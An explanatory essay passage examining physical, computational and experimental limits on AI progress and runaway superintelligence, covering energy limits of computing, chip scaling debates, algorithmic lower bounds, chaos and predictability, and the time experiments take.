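The speed of light matters most for large machines. The fastest nerve fibers carry signals at roughly 100 meters per second, so a signal needs about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light covers 450 kilometers in that time, so a signal could cross a computer of that width about as quickly as it crosses a brain. A machine that ran a million times faster than a brain would have to fit into 45 centimeters to keep the delay as short relative to its speed. It could be larger, but its distant parts would have to work more independently.

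The Landauer limit follows from the entropy formula S = k ln W, where W is the number of possible states. A bit of memory can be in either of two states. Erasing it, by resetting it to zero regardless of its value, leaves only one, so the memory loses k ln 2 of entropy. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, so at temperature T they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. Cooling the computer lowers this minimum but saves no energy overall on Earth. At 3 kelvins, each erasure would release a hundredth as much heat as at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use 99 times that much energy to pump the heat back up to room temperature.

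Bremermann's limit and the Margolus–Levitin limit both come from quantum mechanics, which sets a minimum time for a system with a given energy to change into a distinguishable state. The energy in the Margolus–Levitin formula is the energy the machine contains, not the energy it uses up. Theorists have since found ways around this limit for computers with access to quantum memory, so the limit partly depends on what counts as a step.

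Engineers will not reach these limits soon. A present-day AI chip performs around 10^16 operations per second and weighs a few kilograms with its casing, so it is more than 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below Bremermann's limit. To get close, a machine would have to turn its whole mass into energy for computing. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer in the form of a black hole would perform about 5 × 10^50 operations per second but evaporate after about 10^-19 seconds. Bekenstein's limit, which comes from the physics of black holes, is similarly remote. An ordinary one-terabyte drive holds 8 × 10^12 bits, and the thermodynamics of normal matter would keep any real memory well below 10^42 bits.

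### From present chips to the Landauer limit

The Landauer limit, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is much closer to current hardware. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chips could become about 3 million times more energy-efficient before reaching it, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. At room temperature, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 for chips in early 2025.

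A factor of 3 million is 21.5 doublings. If efficiency doubles every two years, roughly the recent pace for AI chips, it will reach the limit after 43 years, in about 2068. At three years per doubling, it would get there in about 2089. If machine researchers cut the doubling time to six months, efficiency would reach the limit in less than 11 years.

The figure of 10 erasures is the weak point in this calculation. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains several hundred logic gates, and most of them discard about a bit each time they operate. At 300 erasures per operation, the limit falls to 10^18 operations per joule, which is five orders of magnitude above the efficiency of early 2025 instead of 6.5. To get down to 10, a circuit would have to clear most of its intermediate results without erasing them, which requires some reversible computing. Real switches also need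 a margin above kT ln 2, or thermal noise would keep flipping them.

Reversible computing might avoid the limit, because Landauer's argument applies only when information disappears. An AND gate turns two input bits into one output bit, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its input. A computer made of such gates could calculate a result, copy it into blank memory and then run the calculation backward, which would return its working memory to the starting state without erasing anything. In principle, the energy per operation could then fall below kT ln 2. However, these circuits save energy by running slowly, so they would need many more chips to do the same work in the same time, and correcting errors would still erase bits.

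### Software, chips and factories

More efficient chips are only one source of progress in computing. Forethought measures progress by effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. Halving the operations an algorithm needs counts as much as doubling the hardware. The note, which Forethought calls rough, estimates how far each source of progress could go before reaching a physical limit.

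| Source of progress | Estimated room, in orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 (9 to 15) | People learn with far fewer operations than AI, and could themselves learn more efficiently |
| Chip technology | About 2 with current technology, about 6 in all | A 200-fold gain that the research group Epoch AI considers possible, then the Landauer limit |
| Chip production on Earth | About 5 | AI takes 100 times its present share of electricity, and solar power raises energy supply 3,000-fold |
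| Chip production in space | About 9 more | Solar panels in space capture all the sun's output |

The total is 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with the whole output of the sun.

The software figure is the shakiest. Forethought assumes that a human brain performs 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning and that training "GPT-6" would take 10^29, a gap of five orders of magnitude. In March 2025, the second number was an extrapolation from earlier models. A training run of that size would take about 15,000 of the largest racks Nvidia was then planning for 2027, working for four months. If a model trained with 10^27 operations can learn as much as a person, the gap shrinks to three orders of magnitude. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, since people spend little of their lives in concentrated study and evolution had to build brains out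 of biological materials. With the smaller gap, the total falls from 9 to 15 orders of magnitude to between 7 and 13. Forethought's reasons for expecting some room for improvement on the brain are sensible, but they hardly determine how much.

The estimate for production on Earth is too generous. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), so a 3,000-fold increase would be 60,000 terawatts. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Panels that turn a quarter of the light into electricity could not supply 60,000 terawatts even if they covered the whole planet. Covering a tenth of the land would yield roughly 750 terawatts, about 37 times present use. That lowers the estimate for production on Earth from five orders of magnitude to about three and a half.

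Even on the pessimistic estimates of 7 orders of magnitude from software, 5 from chips and 3.5 from production, effective compute could grow by more than 15 orders of magnitude. Each step in OpenAI's GPT series traditionally used about 100 times as much raw computing power as the one before, so this growth would be enough for seven more steps of that size. Each step might not bring the same gain in ability, and might be unaffordable, but physical limits leave room for machines far beyond the present ones.

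### Waste heat

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. This sets a limit on growth that no chip design can remove, as long as the computers stay on Earth and use energy that would not otherwise have warmed it.

If energy use rose a hundredfold, from 20 to 2,000 terawatts, and the extra energy came from fission, fusion or fuel, the heat would average 3.9 watts per square meter over the Earth's surface of about 510 trillion square meters. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has almost the same effect on the planet's energy balance, and would eventually warm the Earth by about 3 °C. Solar panels on the ground mostly avoid the problem because the sunlight would have heated the ground anyway, though dark panels on pale sand absorb more than the sand did. Power beamed down from panels in space would add heat, as fission and fusion do.

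Energy use growing at 2.3% a year would take 200 years to rise a hundredfold, but if it doubled every year, it would take less than seven. Waste heat could therefore become a problem within a decade of runaway growth.

Machines would already have changed the world before waste heat stopped their growth. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, or roughly 3 to 10 billion watts. Their power use could grow hundreds of thousands of times before they alone reached 2,000 terawatts. Even at today's efficiency, that much power would support 2 × 10^28 operations per second. If a brain does 10^24 operations in its first 20 years, that is as much computation as 1,500 brains for every person alive. Waste heat therefore limits how large a machine civilization on Earth could become, but it does not rule out machines progressing faster than humans.

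### Memory and the claim that chips have stalled

Practical obstacles could end progress much sooner. Tim Dettmers makes one of the more detailed cases for this in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). Dettmers, who works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, helped develop methods for running AI models with less memory. He argues that people who expect superintelligence treat computing as abstract and forget that chips have to move data.

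A processor can work only on numbers that have reached it, and moving them takes more time and energy as the distance grows. Dettmers gives the example of caches, the small stores of memory built into a chip. Larger caches use the same technology as the smallest but are slower because their contents lie farther from the circuits that do the arithmetic. Smaller transistors reduce the time and energy needed for arithmetic but help much less with moving data, so memory now takes up most of a chip's area. Dettmers writes that a manufacturer could easily fit far more arithmetic circuits onto a chip, but the extra circuits would sit idle for lack of data.

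The essay *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives an example using Nvidia's older H100 chips. A model that takes up 1.6 terabytes runs on 20 of them. To produce one piece of text, the chips need about 0.05 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 27 milliseconds to read the model from memory, so they use about 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity. Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, since the chips can then read the model once for all of them. In this example, keeping the arithmetic circuits busy would take about 500 simultaneous requests. But each user's conversation also occupies memory, which limits how many fit.

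Dettmers's second claim is that chips have almost stopped improving. He dates the peak in performance per dollar to around 2018. He says later gains came from one-time features, such as faster memory stacks, special circuits for matrix arithmetic, and numbers with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expected the gains from better arrangements of chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. Each equal step in AI performance takes a multiple of the resources the last one took. Cheaper chips used to offset this growth, and without them he expected "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling". A superintelligence would face the same limits, so he thinks it could fill gaps in what is possible but could not set off runaway improvement.

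Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the company Together AI, replied a week later. He argued, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), that leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that systems serving users often use less than 10%. Better coordination between software and hardware could recover much of the unused capacity. The models of 2025 had also been trained on older chips, so their quality was little evidence of what the newest chips could do. In January 2026 the two discussed their essays on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers again stressed the burden of moving data and Fu stressed the performance that developers leave unused.

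Fu's figures show some room for improvement, but not much. Going from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain, and no real system reaches 100%. Starting from 5%, the gain could be at most a factor of 20. Developers can make these gains only once, as Dettmers would expect. They add a few years of progress, and the case against his ceiling depends more on whether the chips themselves keep improving.

So far they have. Nvidia presented its Rubin chip in January 2026, a month after Dettmers's essay. Nvidia says Rubin does 3.5 times as much 4-bit arithmetic in training as the earlier Blackwell chip and reads memory 2.8 times as fast. Both chips support 4-bit numbers, so the gain does not come from another cut in precision. Rubin also draws more power, so the improvement per joule is perhaps a factor of two. Early estimates put a rack of Rubin chips at about $5 million, against $4 million for Blackwell.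 If those estimates are roughly right, a dollar buys about 2.8 times as much arithmetic and 2.2 times as much memory speed.

Dettmers was right that memory lags behind arithmetic, and the gap widened again with Rubin. But his claim that chips would no longer improve meaningfully looks wrong after a single generation. His forecast for racks runs to 2027 and could still come true. He also suggested that AI progress might be reaching a plateau, but it did not plateau in 2026, when AI models produced the mathematical results described at the end of this section.

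### Energy and the brain

Dettmers offers the human brain as a precedent for a physical ceiling. Cooking gave our ancestors more usable calories and so allowed larger brains, but he argues that a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support her own brain and her fetus's if both were larger than ours. If he is right, the limit comes from digestion and does not apply to data centers, which run on electricity. A 100-megawatt data center draws as much power as 5 million human brains.

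In *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan argue that a superintelligence would probably need orders of magnitude more energy than industrial society has available. They write that present chips use orders of magnitude more energy than brains for comparable work, and that a superintelligence would have to surpass a large population of people, not just one person.

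The usual reply is that a brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human intelligence at that power, and AI's present energy use reflects poor engineering. A commenter on the essay *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* gives the example of a 20-year-old genius, whose brain has used only about 3 megawatt-hours since birth. The essay's author objected that this leaves out evolution, which used a vast amount of energy to find the design that a newborn starts with. The commenter answered that the search may have taken a lot of energy, but writing down its result, about 700 megabytes of DNA, takes a negligible amount. Engineers do have to search for their own design, but they don't have to repeat evolution's search, and they can copy a design once they have it.

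The same essay makes its own argument from the Landauer limit. It assumes that reversible computing is impractical and that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, because work never divides perfectly among processors and running a chip faster takes disproportionately more power. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the essay's cost estimate, which the commenter gives as one euro per 10^22 operations, is not a physical limit. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, one euro buys 18 million joules, enough for about 5 × 10^26 operations on chips at the Landauer limit, or 50,000 times the essay's figure.

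Whether Stiefel and Coggan are right about present hardware depends on how much computation a brain does. If a lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations, as Forethought estimates, and the brain uses 3 megawatt-hours in that time, it does about 9 × 10^13 operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 did 10^13, so the brain was nine times as efficient. At 20% utilization, the figure Fu gives for training, it was 46 times as efficient. At that utilization, the chips could repeat a lifetime of human learning for 140 megawatt-hours, or about $14,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, if they had software that learned as efficiently as a person. Training a large AI model takes far more energy, mainly because the software needs so many more operations, and software can improve without a new kind of chip.

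The argument about populations has a similar result. At the same rate, 10 million brains do about 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second. Early-2025 chips at 20% utilization would need 8 gigawatts to match them. That is about 0.2% of the world's electricity, within the range Forethought gives for AI chips in early 2025, and the newer Rubin chips would need perhaps half as much. For Stiefel and Coggan to be right, brains would have to do roughly a thousand times more useful computation than Forethought assumes. Matching 10 million of them would then take 8 terawatts, more than twice the world's electricity supply. Published estimates of the brain's computation differ by several orders of magnitude, so a figure that high isn't absurd, but it would be near the top of the range.

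Stiefel and Coggan restrict their conclusion to the foreseeable future and current computer architectures, and suggest that imitating biology could be a way around the limit. Although the paper's title calls the limit hard, it is therefore a forecast about one kind of hardware.

### Limits on algorithms

If software has the most room to improve, a mathematical limit on algorithms could matter more than any limit on chips. Matrix multiplication is a natural place to look for one, because multiplying these grids of numbers takes up most of the computing in modern AI. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices needs about n³ multiplications. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), people long assumed that no method could be faster. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that two-by-two matrices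 require eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven. Splitting larger matrices into blocks and applying his method repeatedly lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

The smallest exponent that suffices for multiplying very large matrices is called ω (omega). It cannot be less than 2, because the answer alone contains n² numbers. In August 2026 the best upper bound was about 2.371, and *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online catalog of open problems, listed ω = 2 as the current conjecture. The entry also reported that the leading method, even in very general forms, could not lower the bound below about 2.31.

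In October 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, by starting from identities for multiplying polynomials. The barrier did not apply to this proof because the model used a different method. OpenAI's argument did not give the faster algorithm explicitly, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) soon constructed one. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) simplified the proof and extended it from the complex numbers to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

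Then, on November 24, OpenAI published a proof that nothing can do better. Any circuit that multiplies two n-by-n matrices exactly needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, so ω is exactly 9/4. Kasanmascheff outlines the argument in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. It starts from a network that detects duplicates in a list by sorting it and comparing neighboring entries. If matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, one could compress many such networks into one that is smaller than a network for that task can be. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the number than by a proof of any exponent above 2.

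This limit is real but mild. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, n² is 10^8, n^2.25 is 10^9 and n³ is 10^12. Ignoring constant factors, the proof rules out only the last tenfold speedup that researchers had hoped for. In practice, constant factors determine which method is faster, and they are so large for the theoretically fastest methods that, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, nobody had yet found a case where the 9/4 method saved time. The lower bound also covers only exact multiplication. AI models already work with rounded numbers, and a better model might multiply fewer matrices.

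Mathematicians have proved very few ceilings of this kind. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that the November argument also contains a result about checking whether a list has repeated entries. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that a circuit of simple logic gates needs at least n(log n)^a gates to check a list of length n, where a is some positive constant. This bound grows only slightly faster than n, but earlier proofs for general circuits and comparable problems had never got beyond growth in direct proportion to n. Williams described the subject as almost a black hole for research since the early 1970s. The largest open question in this area, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta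 un problema de informática* (2026), Zamir told New Scientist that the chance of settling it one day may have gone from 1% to 5%.

Without proofs, computer scientists had relied on well-tested assumptions, and two of the most important turned out to be false in October 2026. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had improved on it only by minor factors. The other concerned finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, for which the standard method takes about n³ steps. Researchers assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and used this to explain why the search for faster algorithms for many other problems also seemed to have stalled.

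*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the underlying algorithm, and the two researchers simplified, strengthened and extended it. Earlier work had reduced both problems to questions about triangles in a network, or equivalently about selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Ordinary fast multiplication computes every entry. The new algorithm uses a method from 1982 but skips the operations needed only for unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month.

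For a list of a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 reduces the work by less than 2%, again ignoring constant factors. To halve the work, the list would need about 10^376 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the result matters for arguments about ceilings, because researchers had translated dozens of problems into one another to show that all of them were hard. Once one of them had a faster algorithm, those translations produced faster algorithms for many of the others. When a presumed minimum amount of work rests on decades of failed attempts, it is evidence about the people who tried and the methods they used, and a different kind of problem-solver may find a faster method.

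The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, another famous assumption, also survived. It concerns the task of finding values that make a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables true. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps, and the hypothesis states that no method can lower the base of 2 for all such formulas. If so, each additional variable doubles the work in the hardest cases. Even Forethought's full 32 orders of magnitude of growth in computing, with all the sun's energy, would then let a brute-force search handle only about 106 more variables. Existing programs can solve many engineering formulas with millions of variables because these formulas usually have enough structure, so the hypothesis would make some problems permanently hard without holding back most useful work.

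## Uncertainty, measurement and the time that experiments take

Even a computer of unlimited speed would lack some information, because the laws of physics make it unavailable to anyone. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) makes this one of several arguments against runaway machine intelligence in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Nobody can know both the position and the momentum of a particle with complete accuracy, or know for certain when a radioactive atom will decay, and the same will be true of any machine we build. Intelligence may also have limits that emerge from complexity. Walsh gives the example of Dunbar's number, which is based on an observed correlation between brain size and group size in primates and suggests that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships.

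Walsh thinks that a machine's limits are probably much higher than a brain's. He does not claim that people are close to such a limit, only that we have no reason to assume the limits are far above us. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that it would lead to runaway self-improvement. Unknowable facts would support that doubt only if a machine needed to know them to build a better machine.

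### Four obstacles to an answer

People who appeal to uncertainty often have different obstacles in mind, and greater intelligence does not help equally with all of them.

| Obstacle | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum randomness | When a particular atom will decay | Nothing, if quantum theory is right |
| Chaos | The weather on a given day next month | Finer measurements, up to a point |
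| Missing data | Whether a new drug prolongs life | An experiment |
| Cost of computation | Perfect play in chess | Better algorithms, faster computers or an approximate answer |

Quantum randomness is the firmest of these limits. Colbeck and Renner (2010), in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, proved that no extension of quantum theory can predict future measurements better than the theory already does, provided that experimenters can choose their measurements freely. The proof also assumes that the observed statistics agree with quantum theory, as *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) explains. Under these assumptions, even a superintelligence could not discover a deeper theory that reveals when an atom will decay. The result would not apply if quantum theory were wrong, but there is no sign that it is.

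But the randomness of single atoms mostly averages out in large groups. Out of a trillion carbon-14 atoms, about half will decay in 5,700 years, and quantum theory predicts the number to roughly one part in a million. Engineers use the same theory to design lasers and computer chips. Quantum randomness becomes a practical problem when something amplifies it, as chaos does.

The line between randomness and missing data can depend on the observer. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a coin toss, which is random to the person calling it but predictable to a robot watching it through a high-speed camera.

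Walsh points out that even exponentially improving computers cannot keep up with problems if the computation they require grows faster than exponentially. He concedes that these results usually concern the worst case, and that much of AI consists of shortcuts that work well in practice. But for some problems, even a good approximation is infeasible in the worst case, unless P equals NP. One example is a logical formula made of many clauses, each of which connects three different yes-or-no variables with "or". Setting the variables at random satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a noticeably better share for every such formula, even when a perfect solution exists. His proof does not establish whether AI research depends on solving problems of this kind.

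### How much foresight precision can buy

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) finds that errors in AI weather models double about every 1.5 to 2.3 days. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If a superintelligence made the initial measurements a million times more precise, the error would need about 20 more doublings to grow as large, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The forecast would stay useful for another 40 days. A further millionfold gain in precision would add only 40 more.

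Pinball is even harder to predict. Heninger (2023), then at the research group AI Impacts, calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. An uncertainty the size of an atom grows as large as the bumpers after 12 bounces, while an uncertainty of a tenth of a millimeter, a million times larger, takes between three and four. A millionfold gain in precision therefore adds fewer than nine predictable bounces, and nobody can launch a ball more precisely than the atoms of its surface allow. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that atomic-scale uncertainty, which quantum mechanics guarantees, can make the motion of ordinary objects unpredictable surprisingly quickly, for any intelligence.

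Real weather probably can't be forecast as far ahead as the 40-day calculation suggests, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. An error in the position of a storm system takes days to double. An error in a single cloud doubles sooner, and one in a small eddy inside the cloud sooner still. The small errors then spread to larger scales and spoil the forecast of the storm. Edward Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that in such a system, reducing the initial error cannot extend the forecast beyond a fixed time. In his model that time was about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

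The physicist Tim Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the ceiling with a simple sum. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometers wide in the best global models, and treat the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that such a model can forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the boxes adds smaller eddies to the model, but if the errors in those eddies grow twice as fast, the gain is only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter of seven days, and so on:

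7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days

Twenty halvings would shrink the boxes to a centimeter across and take at least 10^18 times as much computing, since each halving multiplies the number of boxes and requires shorter time steps. The forecast would still fall about half a second short of 14 days.

### How firm the weather limit is

The two-week limit is plausible but not established. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to the 1969 model is that it describes flow in two dimensions while emphasizing a distribution of energy that does not suit large weather systems. Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the fixed limit follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the motion of fluids. An AI system has since proved that solutions of these equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid,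 but the proof does not establish how far ahead meteorologists can forecast.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure to a 1966 report, in which errors doubled every five days, and list later estimates of between 15 and 23 days. They also challenge the limit by adjusting the initial state of Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast, for 732 starting times in 2020, to bring its forecasts closer to what happened. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days.

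Finding the adjustments required knowing the outcome, so these were not real forecasts. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting states into another AI model, the error fell by at most 21%, so much of the improvement probably came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. The result does show that GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for weeks from some starting states. Nobody yet knows whether forecasters could find such states in time to use them.

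AI has already overcome another apparent limit, on how much data weather forecasting needs. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI models trained on about 40 years of data now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. Researchers once estimated that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records, assuming that a forecaster would look for a nearly identical day and see what happened next. Neural networks instead learn general patterns and can apply what happened in one region to another.

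Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that these models also succeed because their training data leave out most small, fast motions. The models learn the average effect of these motions on large weather systems without learning how quickly errors in them grow. To test this, the researchers trained networks on a simplified chaotic system. Networks trained on every detail behaved more like the real system but forecast its large-scale motion about seven times worse. The Chinese weather model Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour at a step did so for only 2.0 days. A forecaster can therefore do better by ignoring details that do not matter for the question. However, *Turbulence Physics Governs a Scaling Law for the Machine-Learning Predictability Ceiling* (2026) notes that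 the practical horizon has stayed at roughly one to two weeks.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

The usual reply to arguments from chaos is that an agent that can act on a system does not need to predict it far ahead. Around 1950, John von Neumann gave a talk at Princeton on using computers in meteorology. According to Today in Science History, the physicist Freeman Dyson later summed up its message in his own words: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control."

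Frequent correction keeps errors from accumulating. If errors double every two days and a controller corrects them once a day, they grow by only 41% between corrections, however long the process runs. Good pinball players similarly limit errors by catching the ball on a flipper, aiming it at a ramp that returns it to the flippers, and avoiding the bumpers. According to a comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, professionals can play for days without losing a ball. Another comment says that faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for one another. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but fast control systems can hold it in place without being very intelligent.

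Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system, since a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) shows this in a well-known toy model whose path normally wanders between two regions shaped like a butterfly's wings. Small, well-timed nudges kept the path in one wing.

*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a simulated tropical cyclone. The controller received imperfect observations and could forecast only one hour ahead. Every hour for three days, it chose where to remove water vapor from the lowest layer of air, often about 250 kilometers from the storm's center. The storm weakened in all of the six settings tested except the one that restricted the interventions to the fewest places. The area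 treated at any one time could be under 1,000 square kilometers, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier proposal for cooling the ocean.

Sawada and colleagues do not claim that anybody could do this to a real storm. Their interventions would require cutting evaporation from the sea by a quarter to a half and moving the equipment every hour. Control needs scarce sensors and machinery as well as intelligence.

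Another objection to the argument from chaos, made in *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, is that the same reasoning would also show that humans cannot plan. Humans can plan because much of the world is regular, and the argument works against superintelligence only if people have already found nearly all of the useful regularity. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* adds that a capable planner would choose plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things. This seems right for AI research. Computer circuits restore each signal to a clean 0 or 1 before a small error can grow, so a machine improving its software has little need to predict a chaotic system.

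### Thought without experiment

Missing data is a more serious problem, because every science depends on data. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, makes this his main reason for dismissing the singularity in *Thinkism*. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. He imagines that people recognize a smarter-than-human AI on February 12, 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and expects "not much" to happen the next day.

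Kelly argues that no intelligence could work out how cells age by reading everything published so far, because the literature does not contain the necessary facts. Finding them requires experiments, and experiments on cells take days, months or years. Even physicists a thousand times more intelligent would need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, perhaps significantly, but expects the time that experiments take to limit the pace.

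Suppose a drug lowers the risk of dying within five years from 10% to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this reduction at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a clinical trial needs about 13,500 patients in each of two groups. A superintelligence might design a better drug, but it could not detect so small a difference in deaths with a few dozen patients.

Researchers can study more patients at once by running experiments in parallel, but this doesn't shorten the five years. They can also look for an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicts survival. Showing that it does usually takes a long trial of its own.

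Simulation might also reduce the time that experiments take. Kelly answers that people must still test a simulated cell against real cells, at the speed of real cells. This is true of building a simulation but less true of using one. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over half a century, and it has since predicted more than 200 million. Those predictions have taken the place of a great many experiments. This works when the new cases resemble the old ones closely enough, and success with proteins does not guarantee that they will for a whole human body.

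Kelly's argument does not fully support his conclusion that the singularity is an illusion. He refutes the idea that a superintelligence would solve everything within days, but even ten years of progress in biology in one year might be too fast for people to follow.

### A project with a fixed experimental stage

The amount that faster thinking can speed up science depends on the share of research time spent thinking. Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, of which 80 are thinking and 20 are an experiment that nobody can shorten. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days. If the thinking becomes instant, the project still takes 20 days, so no AI, however intelligent, could make it more than five times faster.

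Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes how much faster a whole project gets when only part of it speeds up. If thinking takes a share f of the project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes 1/(f/s + 1 − f) times faster.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
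| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Vaccines are close to the worst case for saving time through faster design. According to a comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, people can already design an mRNA vaccine in two days, while testing, manufacture and approval may take a year or more. Making the design instant would save about half a percent of the time.

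The experimental stage in the example can sometimes be shortened. If the 20 days consist of ten two-day experiments, done one after another only because the laboratory has one machine, ten machines could finish in two days. With instant thinking, the project would then be 50 times faster. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, extra machines do not help, but a more intelligent researcher might need fewer experiments, and a good simulation could replace some of them.

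A laboratory can also run many projects at once, so the fivefold limit applies to the time each project takes, not to the number that finish each year. But in a runaway, each project builds on the last, so the time per project matters. If each project makes the researchers 10% better, their ability doubles in about two years at 100 days per project, and in less than five months at 20 days. If projects could not get shorter than 20 days, growth would be exponential, but ability would still increase more than fivefold every year.

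### What the limits of superintelligence leave open

Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Besides the energy and speed limits of computing, they list five kinds of limit:

- **Real time.** Some experiments have to run at the world's own pace because nobody can simulate the system precisely enough. Living organisms, economies and societies are examples.
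- **Physical manipulation.** Moving and assembling matter takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements that are logically possible cannot exist in a finite space.
- **Observability.** Knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision, which limits both prediction and control.
- **Complexity.** Some problems need more computation than any computer could perform.
- **Logic.** No program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, and any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

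They warn that this list rarely shows whether a particular achievement is possible. It does not settle, for example, whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the preindustrial climate. Provably perfect chess is out of reach, but this hardly matters in practice because methods that need much less computation already play far better than any person. A useful negative result would also have to show that a problem has no good approximate solution, and theorists understand limits on approximation much less well. For many problems, we may only be able to learn how good an approximation can be by finding it and running it.

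The time that experiments take would limit AI more if current systems cannot form new concepts. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the paper, suggests that systems trained on human writing may stay within human ideas. A modern model trained only on texts written before Newton would probably not arrive at quantum mechanics, because it would lack the concepts the theory needs. If AI has to discover such concepts from raw observations and check them against the world, its progress could slow to the pace of experimental science. Genewein and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and add that a large group of AI systems might still surpass human organizations even if no single system went beyond human concepts.

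### A runaway confined to software

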